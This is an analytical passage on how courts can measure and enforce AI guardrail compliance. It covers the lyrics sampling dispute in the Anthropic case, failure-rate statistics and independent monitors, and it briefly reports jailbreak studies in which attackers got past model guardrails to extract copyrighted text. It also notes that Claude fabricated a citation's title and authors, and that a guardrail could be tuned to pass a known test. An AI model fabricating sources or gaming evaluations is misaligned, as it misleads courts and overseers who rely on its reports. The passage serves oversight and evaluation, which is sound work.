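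The judge changed course when it became clearer that the publishers intended to present evidence that the guardrails had failed. In October she held that Anthropic was entitled to learn how often the guardrails had worked. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025) quotes the three counts she ordered from a sample of 5 million records: how many prompts came from the publishers or their agents, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many ran into the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics.

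The parties then disputed another set of about 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. The publishers objected that figures from a keyword search could mislead because it was not a random sample. They were right that nobody could use it to estimate how often Claude's users ask for lyrics. But Anthropic wanted to know how many of the publishers' own prompts in the set had failed, and counting those doesn't require a random sample. Van Keulen ordered the same three counts, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports.

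In December she went further and ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and answer from the investigation since the lawsuit began, including prompts that lawyers had drafted and passed to investigators. The publishers planned to have witnesses testify that they had obtained lyrics despite the guardrails, using prompts that "anyone could do", and Anthropic could not test that claim without seeing the prompts that had not worked. She said a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator. The lawyers' own attempts stayed protected, as did the prompts from before the lawsuit, for which Anthropic received only totals.

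Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, an article from the law firm Gibson Dunn, warns companies that such testing can become a "discovery trap". A plaintiff worried about this can have lawyers explore the product privately to learn what is worth testing, then have an investigator run a fixed list of prompts and record every result, expecting the other side to read the record. This is better than testing less or leaving all the testing to lawyers whose prompts stay secret, as a nervous plaintiff might.

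*Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 reply cites expert analysis that its current guardrails are "extremely effective". That description could fit a failure rate of 1% or 0.001%. A judge would need the rate, the requests used to measure it and the number of attempts.

### How many user records were enough

Using real records avoids the complaint about investigators, but most of those records have nothing to do with lyrics. In March 2025, Judge van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" from six months of Claude's records, 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. The order also barred the company from arguing later that the sample did not represent the whole period (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic,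 noted in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that statisticians normally apply "statistically significant" to results, not samples. Chen took the judge to mean a representative sample.

Chen's formula for the size of such a sample is n = Z² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × E²). Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of records that contain a request for lyrics. E is the relative margin of error, so at 25%, an estimate of 60 requests per million could be off by about 15 in either direction. Both sides accepted 95% confidence and a share of 0.006%, but they disagreed about E.

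| Proposal | Records | Relative margin of error | Lyrics requests it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million | 25% | 60 |
| The judge's order | 5 million | About 11.3% | 300 |
| The publishers | 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 |

The formula is easier to understand from the last column. For rare events, the margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events in the sample, so halving the margin takes four times as many records. The formula gives 25.6 million records for a 5% margin. The publishers' figure is slightly lower, probably because they corrected for the size of the whole dataset, which held hundreds of millions of records.

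Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) sets out both arguments. The publishers said a small sample would miss rare but important records, such as those of an Anthropic founder using Claude to look up their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had always described requests for lyrics as common, and were now treating them like "lightning strikes". This reply did not settle the matter, because requests for lyrics could be numerous in total and still be a tiny share of all records.

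At the hearing, both sides' experts accepted that any margin between 10% and 25% would be statistically valid. Van Keulen chose 5 million records, which gives a margin of 11.3%. She may well have started from the round number of records rather than from the margin.

Anthropic had used Claude to format citations in Chen's declaration, and Claude had given a real article a false title and authors. In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), van Keulen struck the paragraph defending the 25% margin, which contained that citation, and wrote that the mistake undermined the declaration's credibility.

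Chen had more success arguing about how to select the records. The publishers wanted all the records from certain days before and after they sued. Chen objected that weekdays differ from weekends, that Claude's user base was growing fast, and that the publishers' investigators may have been unusually active around the filing date. Van Keulen ordered a random selection of 2.5 million records from before the lawsuit and 2.5 million from after it.

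The equal split makes the two periods easier to compare, but it makes a simple average misleading. The earlier period lasted 27 days and the later one 156. Calculating a rate for the full six months requires weighting each half of the sample by the number of records it represents.

A more serious limitation is that the parties chose the sample size to estimate how often people ask for lyrics, not how often the guardrail fails when they do. Each half probably contains only about 150 such requests. Even if the guardrail had stopped all 150, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 2%. The records also end more than nine months before the lyrics order took effect, so they cannot serve as the baseline that the order lacks.

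The parties in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, part of the copyright litigation against OpenAI, nevertheless borrowed the calculation. They used the formula "and parameters" from the lyrics case to arrive at two samples of 5 million rows each. Those parameters include the 0.006% share, an estimate of how often Claude's users asked for lyrics. There is no obvious reason why ChatGPT users should ask for newspaper articles at the same rate.

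A larger set of Claude records may become available. In July 2026 a judge ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs, half from before 28 January and half from between that date and 24 March, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). If requests for lyrics are still as common as the parties assumed, each half contains about 15,000 of them, enough to measure quite small changes in the guardrail.

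### What a clean result proves

If a tester sends 300 independent requests and the guardrail stops them all, the failure rate may still be above zero, but the tester can say with 95% confidence that it is at most 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely.

If a safeguard has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Testing 3,000 requests without a failure therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and a claim of at most one in 100,000 needs 300,000 requests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

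Comparing two versions of a guardrail takes many more requests. Suppose an order forbids a material decline, and an update doubles the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, the test needs about 4,700 prompts per version. The tester would expect about 24 failures before the update and 47 after it. Detecting the larger hypothetical change in the earlier lyrics order example, from 2% to 4%, would take about 1,140 prompts per version.

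These numbers matter most when a company has a duty not to make a guardrail worse. With 500 prompts per version, a tester would detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% less than one time in five. A company could run that test, find no significant difference and announce that its guardrail was as good as before. The result would barely support that claim, because the test would usually find no significant difference even if the failure rate had doubled. A fairer test would set the largest acceptable increase in advance and require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the true increase is smaller.

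### Repeated attempts

If a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting the forbidden output at least once. This is because the chance that the safeguard blocks all 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A test report should therefore give the number of attempts allowed along with the failure rate.

Published failure rates depend heavily on the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters meant to block dangerous chemical questions. On 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public trial that February, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with a protected model, and four people got past all eight levels. That is just over 1% of participants, but only about one success per 75,000 conversations.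 Neither figure contradicts the 4.4%, because the attackers, tasks and definition of success all differed.

*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models for memorised text by trying to extract whole books. It measured how much of each book the models reproduced in long, almost word-for-word passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without any attempt to defeat their guardrails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers got round its guardrails, then produced 95.8% of the same book. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and stopped at 4%.

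The companies have since released newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. But they show why a test needs both kinds of user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have rated well above Gemini in a test that used only plain requests, but below Gemini in one that measured only the most text a determined person could extract.

The lyrics order covered new models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released less than two months after the order took effect. Ahmed and colleagues tested books, so their result does not show whether the guardrails for lyrics had weakened.

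### Rare failures and false alarms

Nobody can read 5 million records, so a tester has to search them with an automated detector. When failures are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose one record in 100,000 contains a failure. A sample of 5 million records would then contain about 50 failures. If the detector finds all 50 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless records, it adds about 5,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the 5,050 flagged records are real failures, so a tester who reported the raw total would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

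People can check all 5,050 flagged records, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the detector missed. To estimate those, the tester can hide known failures among the records and see how many the detector catches. If it catches 40 of 50 hidden failures, and people confirm 40 real ones among the flagged records, the sample probably contains about 50 real failures. That estimate would still be uncertain by more than a quarter in either direction, because 50 failures is a small number, however many records the sample contains.

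A random sample of all records is an inefficient way to study rare failures. A keyword search like the one that produced Anthropic's 15,000 records finds more failures for the same effort. The tester can use the random sample to estimate how often people ask for lyrics and the keyword search to find examples of what happens when they do.

### When the sums go wrong

The formulas treat prompts as independent trials, but real prompts seldom are. Suppose a tester asks for each of 499 songs in ten wordings, making 4,990 prompts. If Claude has memorised one song especially well, several of its ten wordings may succeed together. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of prompts in each group and r measures how closely their results agree. With ten prompts per song and r at 0.5, the 4,990 prompts carry about as much information as 907 independent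 ones. If the test found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 0.33%, rather than the 0.06% calculated from all 4,990 prompts. For the same effort, the tester would learn more by using more songs with fewer wordings each.

Grading errors cause a similar problem when failures are rare. In a test of 4,700 prompts with a true failure rate of 0.5%, about 24 answers are real failures. A grader who mistakes one harmless answer in 200 for a failure adds about 23 more, which doubles the measured rate. If one grader assesses the old version and a stricter one assesses the new version, the guardrail may seem worse even though it hasn't changed. The tester should mix the answers from both versions and hide from the graders which version produced each answer. Two people should grade at least part of the set independently, and the report should state how often they disagreed.

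The product can also change during the test, so a test that takes two weeks may average the results of two different guardrails. Testers need to record the model version, the date and time, and any settings that affect the answer. Anthropic asked the publishers for similar details in 2025, including the account, the system instructions and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Running the same small set of prompts at the beginning and end of the test can help reveal an unannounced change.

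The hardest problem to correct afterwards is a guardrail that the company has fitted to the test. Anthropic has the list of the 499 songs in the lyrics case. A filter that covered only those songs would get a perfect score on a test that used the list, even though the publishers control millions of others. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but it could happen without bad faith, because engineers fix the failures they know about. The tester should draw new songs at random from the full catalogue for each test and keep them secret until it is over.

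A fixed set of hostile prompts goes out of date even faster. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had measured resistance to old attacks. An order that relies on a hostile test should require that testers know how the guardrail works and have time to adapt their attacks to it.

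### Testing each new version

When a company releases a new model, the tester should run it alongside the old one, which is possible only if the company keeps the old one available. Some prompts should stay the same for comparison, and the rest should be new.

Grading the answers takes more work than sending the prompts. Two sets of 4,700 prompts produce 9,400 answers, which would take one person about 157 hours to grade at a minute each. For lyrics, a computer can compare most answers with the original text and leave only the doubtful ones to people. That doesn't work for medical or psychological advice, because a grader has to understand the whole conversation.

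Frequent testing also produces false alarms by chance. If a company releases 20 versions with no real change in the guardrail, and a tester checks each at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different. An order could call for a second test with new prompts after any bad result, and count a breach only if the second test confirms it. If the output is dangerous, the company could restrict the new version in the meantime.

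## Who checks compliance and what they may see

A tester comparing a new model with its predecessor needs material that only the company has, such as the old version, its settings and often records of users' requests. A court order therefore has to give someone the right to see that material. The lyrics stipulation gives no one that right, but other orders do, and the choice of checker largely determines what anyone learns.

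| Checker | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who receives the results | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff, testing from outside | Answers and refusals | The plaintiff | The company, then the judge if the plaintiff files a motion | Misses filters, logs and quiet changes |
| The company itself | Everything | The company | The plaintiff, a regulator or the court | Has a reason not to look for bad results |
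| A special master | Whatever the judge's order of appointment allows | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The judge | Works slowly and cannot take over the judge's decisions |
| An independent monitor | Whatever the order or contract lists | Usually the company | The court, the plaintiff or an agency | Has a narrow task or depends on the company's data |
| A standing technical committee | Source code, staff, documents and systems | The company | The plaintiffs, who report to the court | Costs a lot and works mostly in secret |

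### Outside tests and the company's own word

Outside testing is cheap, but the company can interfere by closing an account that keeps trying to get round its guardrails, or by recognising the tester's account and applying a stricter filter to it. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Chapman and colleagues want court orders to protect independent researchers from lawsuits when they use public information or data that users have agreed to share. An order about a chatbot would also have to stop the company from closing the researchers' accounts.

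A company knows its own system better than any outsider, but it also decides how hard to look for problems. After ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could discriminate through Facebook, the company promised a system to catch and review discriminatory ads. A year later, ProPublica's reporters bought housing ads that excluded Black users, and Facebook approved them. The Dutch order against Grok also relies on self-reporting, since xAI must confirm its compliance to Offlimits in writing but nobody has a right to inspect its systems.

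An order can make self-certification more reliable by putting named people at risk. In the Google search case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires a compliance officer whom the plaintiffs must approve. Every officer and director must certify each year that they have read the judgment and know that violating it may lead to a finding of contempt. Certification makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later, but it doesn't help the compliance officer measure anything.

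### Special masters and monitors

A special master suits a defined technical question, such as which filter StreamCast should install. In federal court, Rule 53 lets the judge decide what the master may examine and how the parties split the bill, which depends partly on which side made the appointment necessary. The master reports to the judge, who normally must decide afresh any objection to the master's factual findings, so the parties can argue the same point twice.

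Judges also cannot delegate too much. In 1997 a judge appointed law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in an early antitrust case against Microsoft and asked him to propose findings of fact and law. The appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year because Microsoft had not agreed to it and because interpreting the company's earlier decree was the judge's job. Several states later wanted a special master to help enforce the main Microsoft judgment, but the judge in that case refused, eWeek reported.

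An independent monitor usually works for longer. In settlements over police misconduct, for example, the US Department of Justice has set up teams of experts who audit a police department for years, and the police department generally pays for them. Chapman and colleagues recommend monitors for technology companies too, but acknowledge that monitors have an uneven record in policing.

A monitor can also fail because the company doesn't cooperate. In 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking binding commitments about its dealings with news publishers. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's breaches included failing to cooperate with the trustee appointed to monitor it. An order should therefore make obstruction of the monitor a breach in itself. Otherwise the plaintiff has to prove that the guardrail got worse,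 which requires the information that the company withheld.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The closest precedent for a numerical guardrail order is a settlement between the US government and Meta over housing advertisements. The government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its system for delivering these advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. For example, if an advertiser chose an audience that was half women, Meta's algorithm might still show the advertisement mostly to men. The two sides settled immediately, and a federal court in New York approved the agreement on 27 June.

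Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System to make the people who saw a housing advertisement closer in sex and estimated race to those eligible to see it. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes this as a new use of machine learning to deliver advertisements.

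The settlement did not specify how well the system had to work. It gave the parties until 16 December 2022 to negotiate the figures, and if the new system fell short, the agreement would dissolve and the case would return to court, according to RTTNews. Both sides therefore had a reason to agree on a number. They did so after a short extension, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) informed the judge in a letter dated 9 January.

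The letter defines variance as the "earth mover's distance", roughly the share of the audience that would have to change for the two groups to match. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 58% of the impressions (single showings of an advertisement to one user), the variance is 8%. Meta then had to keep the variance for a rising share of its housing advertisements within two limits, 10% and 5%.

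| Housing advertisements with | Characteristic and variance limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
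| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

These targets are far more lenient than the Dutch ban on undressing images. Even at the end of 2023, Meta could comply while 39% of its larger housing advertisements had a racial variance above 5%. But anyone can tell from the table whether a result passes, which is impossible with the lyrics stipulation.

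The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. Appel (2023) reports that Meta hired the firm to verify compliance for the Justice Department, while Marketing Dive says that Meta and the department selected it together. Both accounts can be true, since a company can pay for a reviewer that its opponent has approved. The court kept the power to settle disputes.

Meta met the race targets in a report that appears to cover the last four months of 2023. Among advertisements with at least 300 impressions, 81.3% stayed within the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%, and 58.8% stayed within the 5% limit, against a target of 56.8%. Guidehouse calculated the same percentages as Meta had reported.

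That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guidehouse worked from data that Meta supplied. Detailed records from the period were not available, so Guidehouse supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset it created to represent ten days of advertising. In its first report, it had also relied on Meta's word that some settings, including the threshold for estimating a user's race from surname and address, came from Meta's work with the Justice Department. A later report lists more checks, including one of how Meta sampled the eligible audience. Guidehouse could therefore confirm that Meta's calculations were correct, but it was much less able to detect problems in the underlying records.

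Another difficulty is that the settlement counts impressions rather than the people reached, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half men and half women, and Meta shows it once each to 600 men and three times each to 200 women. Each sex receives 600 impressions, so the variance is zero, although three times as many men as women saw the ad. The paper concludes that Meta could satisfy the terms without meaningfully improving people's access to opportunities. A reviewer assigned to verify the agreed number has no reason to raise this objection.

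The agreement and its targets were due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties or the court extended the term, Meta has since been free to weaken the system without breaking the agreement. It is unclear whether anyone sought an extension or whether Meta still uses the system. The U.S. Department of Justice's public case summary lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with a correction or update that December. The department last revised the summary in January 2025, so it would not show any reports issued since.

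The settlement's timetable would suit a guardrail order better than its method of review. The parties could agree at once that a guardrail's failure rate must stay within a limit, then measure the rate for six months before setting that limit. If they could not agree on one, the plaintiff could revive the injunction motion.

### Microsoft's technical committee

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), which ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, gave its checkers much better access than Guidehouse had. It set up a committee of three software experts to check compliance. Microsoft chose one, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. Anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year was ineligible.

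The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond. Its members could interview employees, copy documents, inspect buildings and study the company's source code. Microsoft paid for all this, including the committee's staff. The members reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach.

The committee's members could not speak publicly about its activities or testify in court, and nobody could use their findings as evidence against Microsoft. If the committee discovered a breach, the plaintiffs had to prove it by other means. These restrictions presumably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but they also prevented the best-informed people in the case from telling the judge at an enforcement hearing what they had found.

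The committee's hardest work concerned the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers, which Microsoft had to document so that competitors' servers could work with Windows. According to Arnao and colleagues, the job was supposed to take nine months but took years, because Microsoft had never recorded the rules systematically and some engineers who knew them had left. The committee compared the documents with the data computers actually sent, found thousands of problems and wrote some of the documentation itself. It also tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before their release.

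The committee and its staff had grown to 40 people by 2006. Microsoft's documentation programme grew from 10 employees to 800 by late 2008, partly because European regulators were making similar demands. The judgment was due to expire in 2007, but the court extended parts of it, and supervision continued until 2011.

A committee checking a chatbot could do much the same thing by comparing the company's description of a guardrail with what the guardrail does. It would have less time, though, because an AI company can rewrite a model's system instructions in an afternoon, whereas years passed between versions of Windows. The committee would need automatic notice of such changes and tests that run without waiting for a meeting.

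### Google's technical committee

Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. His 2025 judgment requires Google to share some search data with competitors and creates a five-member committee to help enforce that duty. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member. Those three then choose the other two by majority, and the federal government's appointee chairs the committee.

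The members have roughly the same access as Microsoft's committee had, including to Google's source code and algorithms, again at the company's expense. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. They must also alert the plaintiffs if Google seems to be evading the judgment's purpose, even if it has not broken the wording. Arnao and colleagues explain why this matters. After a European decision against Google over Android, the company gave users a choice of search engine but made the other search engines bid for a place on the list. They argue that this met the formal duty while doing little for competition. (Their contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which compete with Google and could benefit from strict enforcement.)

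In its brief on the terms, Google (2025) called the plaintiffs' proposal for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests unreasonable. The judgment nevertheless lets the plaintiffs ask for all three, with no fixed limit on the number. Courthouse News reported that Mehta described the committee as an "instrument" to help the Justice Department, and that he did not want to referee minor disputes but would hear significant objections from Google.

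The most useful change since 2002 is that a plaintiff may show the Google committee's reports to the judge when seeking to enforce the judgment, though nobody may use them in any other case. A similar rule would ease the incentive problem from the lyrics case, because other plaintiffs could not use a checker's report on a guardrail's failures. The Google rule covers only the reports, not the facts behind them, so another plaintiff could still request the company's own records in discovery.

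Finding independent members could be harder in AI than it was for Windows, because many of the best experts work for the companies or their competitors. The Google judgment is already less strict than the Microsoft one. It bars people who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, rather than the previous year, and members must wait one year after leaving before they can work for either, rather than two.

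Both committees enforced final judgments, which came after years of litigation. An interim order over a single guardrail would rarely justify 40 staff, but it might justify one or two experts with the same right to interview employees and test the system, especially if the case is likely to last as long as the lyrics dispute has.

### What the Knight-Georgetown review recommends

Chapman and colleagues want a monitor to have a defined mandate, enough money and a clear line of reporting to the court or another authority. Without a clear line, the parties may dispute who is in charge. For example, Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the Federal Trade Commission, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement of 2020.

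The monitor would supervise audits timed to the company's product cycle and carried out by people with no financial interest in a good result. Inside the company, a senior compliance officer would lead a committee drawn from several departments. Pay and performance targets would also stop rewarding the conduct that caused the lawsuit. The review cites settlements with opioid makers that ended bonuses tied to sales volume. An AI company could apply the same idea by not tying a product team's bonuses to how long users keep talking to the chatbot.

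To measure effects over time, the company would run "holdout" experiments, which withhold a design change from some users for at least 12 months so that they can serve as a comparison group. These experiments could show whether a new memory feature makes people use a chatbot compulsively. They are a bad way to test a guardrail against dangerous outputs, because the company would be deliberately leaving the comparison group unprotected. The company could instead test those guardrails by giving the same prompts to the old and new versions without showing anyone the answers.

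The review also recommends that an independent organisation, funded but not controlled by the company, survey users repeatedly. Surveys could catch harms that users notice, such as a chatbot that discourages them from seeing friends. They would be useless for detecting song lyrics or weapons instructions, because users who want these have no reason to report receiving them.

The company would pay an outside institution to publish documents from the lawsuit, except for private information, trade secrets and legal advice. Tobacco companies had to disclose documents this way from 1998, and the resulting archive at the University of California, San Francisco has supported hundreds of publications. This approach would work well for internal emails about a chatbot's risks to children, but publishing details of how a safety filter works could help people defeat it.

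Chapman and colleagues leave out two common remedies because these tend to underperform. Many privacy settlements include employee training, but it has not been shown to change how companies design products. Asking users to consent to risky practices is also weak, because people stop reading requests they see often. Chapman and colleagues also warn that compliance programmes can become a box-ticking exercise and that official compliance reports are often formulaic.

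The review gives clearer grounds for rejecting those two remedies than for recommending some of the others. It often supports a recommendation by citing a similar term in an earlier settlement, which shows that a court can order the remedy but not that it worked. Tech Justice Law, a co-author, also has an interest in broad remedies because it works for plaintiffs. Even so, the review acknowledges that long-term measurement suits attorneys general and regulators better than private plaintiffs, who may lack the resources to supervise it.

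Companies may also accept settlement terms that a judge could not easily impose. In August 2026, Meta settled child-safety claims with 47 state attorneys general and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and change its products. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers doubted the terms would have survived constitutional scrutiny if a court had imposed them.

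### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Records of real use are the best evidence of how a guardrail performs, but they contain private conversations. *The New York Times* and other news publishers ran into this conflict when they sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. That duty lasted until late September.

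The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, after removing information that identified users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, millions of people would lose some privacy so that the publishers could see fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

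The publishers nevertheless had good reasons to want the whole sample. If OpenAI had done the search, it would have decided which outputs resembled their articles closely enough to count. The publishers also needed the irrelevant conversations to calculate how common the relevant ones were, just as Anthropic needed the publishers' failed prompts in the lyrics case. A conversation with no copied article could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Wang refused to reconsider her order in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026, holding that she did not have to choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

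Wang relied on several protections. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI stores, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the sample and for what purpose. Removing identifying details is the least dependable of these protections, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their own words. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

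Anyone could examine the data AOL put on the internet, but a lawyer who tried to identify ChatGPT users would risk sanctions under the protective order. Most of the users' protection therefore comes from that order. It cannot prevent a leak or a hack, though, and the users had no say in whether to take that risk.

A checker who only needs a failure rate can avoid much of the problem by working on the company's own computers. An independent expert could run a detector over the conversations, read those it flags and a random sample of the rest, and take away only the totals and a few redacted examples. But the company must not control the expert's files. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased some of the work that the publishers' lawyers had done while searching its training data on machines it provided. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested.

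### Keeping guardrails secret

A company has reason to hide the details of a guardrail, because competitors could copy them and users could learn how to get around them. The lyrics case therefore left the public with no description of Anthropic's measures. A court can seal such material, so that the judge and the opposing lawyers can read it but the public cannot. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states required "compelling reasons" to seal documents from a preliminary injunction motion that bore closely on the merits. Trade secrets often meet that standard. The risk that a published filter would help someone obtain dangerous instructions seems at least as strong a reason.

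Sealing keeps material from the public but not from the plaintiff, who may be a competitor or careless. Protective orders often add a stricter category that only outside lawyers and approved experts may see. An expert may have to read source code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection. An expert can check an input filter with a list of blocked terms this way, but not a trained refusal, because that behaviour comes from billions of numbers in the model and no lines of code explain it. To check a trained refusal, the expert has to run the model, ideally with its other guardrails on and then off. Some AI companies already give outside evaluators close access under private agreements, so this is a practical request.

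Experts-only access disadvantages the plaintiff, who must decide whether to settle or complain about a breach without seeing the evidence. A short summary that the expert and the company both approve would help. The judge could resolve any dispute about what it may include.

Secrecy can also protect the people who report problems. Google's competitors give the technical committee confidential business information, and Google wanted its lawyers to see everything the committee had considered. Judge Mehta's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), issued on 29 May, limited the lawyers to the important material the committee relied on, because broader access might discourage competitors from speaking openly. Google can still ask for information the committee did not disclose. It can also ask to show a competitor's information to people other than its approved lawyers,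 and may show it to them if the competitor does not reply. An AI company would have a stronger claim to see a report about its guardrail, because its engineers may need the exact prompt to fix the failure, though they usually do not need the name of the person who found it.

The arrangements for Meta and Microsoft had opposite weaknesses. Guidehouse's results are public, but the firm saw little of Meta's underlying data, while Microsoft's committee saw almost everything but could say nothing in public. An order for an AI guardrail could give the checker the same access as Microsoft's committee and still let it publish the failure rate, the number of attempts and a general account of the method. An attacker would learn very little from this information. The checker should keep the successful prompts sealed at least until the company has fixed the fault.

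## How breaches are disputed, punished and repaired

To prove that a company has disobeyed a court, a plaintiff needs more than an accurate failure rate for the company's guardrail. The plaintiff must also show that the court's order forbade what the guardrail let through. The judge then has to find a response that makes the company improve the guardrail.

### From a failed prompt to a ruling

A dispute usually begins when the plaintiff or a monitor finds a forbidden output. Whoever finds it should save a full record at once, because the company may change the guardrail within hours. The plaintiff then notifies the company, as the publishers may do under the lyrics stipulation. The company can fix the fault, deny that the order covers the output, or argue that a rare failure is not a breach.

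If the plaintiff is not satisfied with that answer, she can ask the judge to make the company comply by filing a motion to enforce the order. She can also file a motion for contempt, asking the judge to find that the company disobeyed the order and to sanction it. The company responds in writing, and the judge may hear witnesses and order the company to hand over internal documents. A judge who finds a breach can impose a sanction and tighten the wording that caused the dispute.

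### The American test for contempt

Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt makes a party comply or compensates the other side. Disputes over guardrails would nearly always involve civil contempt.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, defines civil contempt as disobeying "a specific and definite order" by failing to take all reasonable steps to comply. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. She need not prove that the company meant to disobey. The company can defend itself by showing substantial compliance, meaning that it made every reasonable effort to comply and committed only a few technical violations.

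The Supreme Court added another protection in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). Bradley Taggart's business partners sued him, and he went bankrupt before the trial. The bankruptcy court issued an order freeing him from his earlier debts, but the partners later collected legal fees from the old lawsuit. One court held them in contempt. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because they had believed in good faith that the order did not cover the fees, and it considered such a belief a defence even if it was unreasonable. The Supreme Court rejected both this subjective test and anything close to strict liability, according to Justia's *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). A court may find contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) explains that this means the party had no objectively reasonable basis for thinking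 its conduct lawful.

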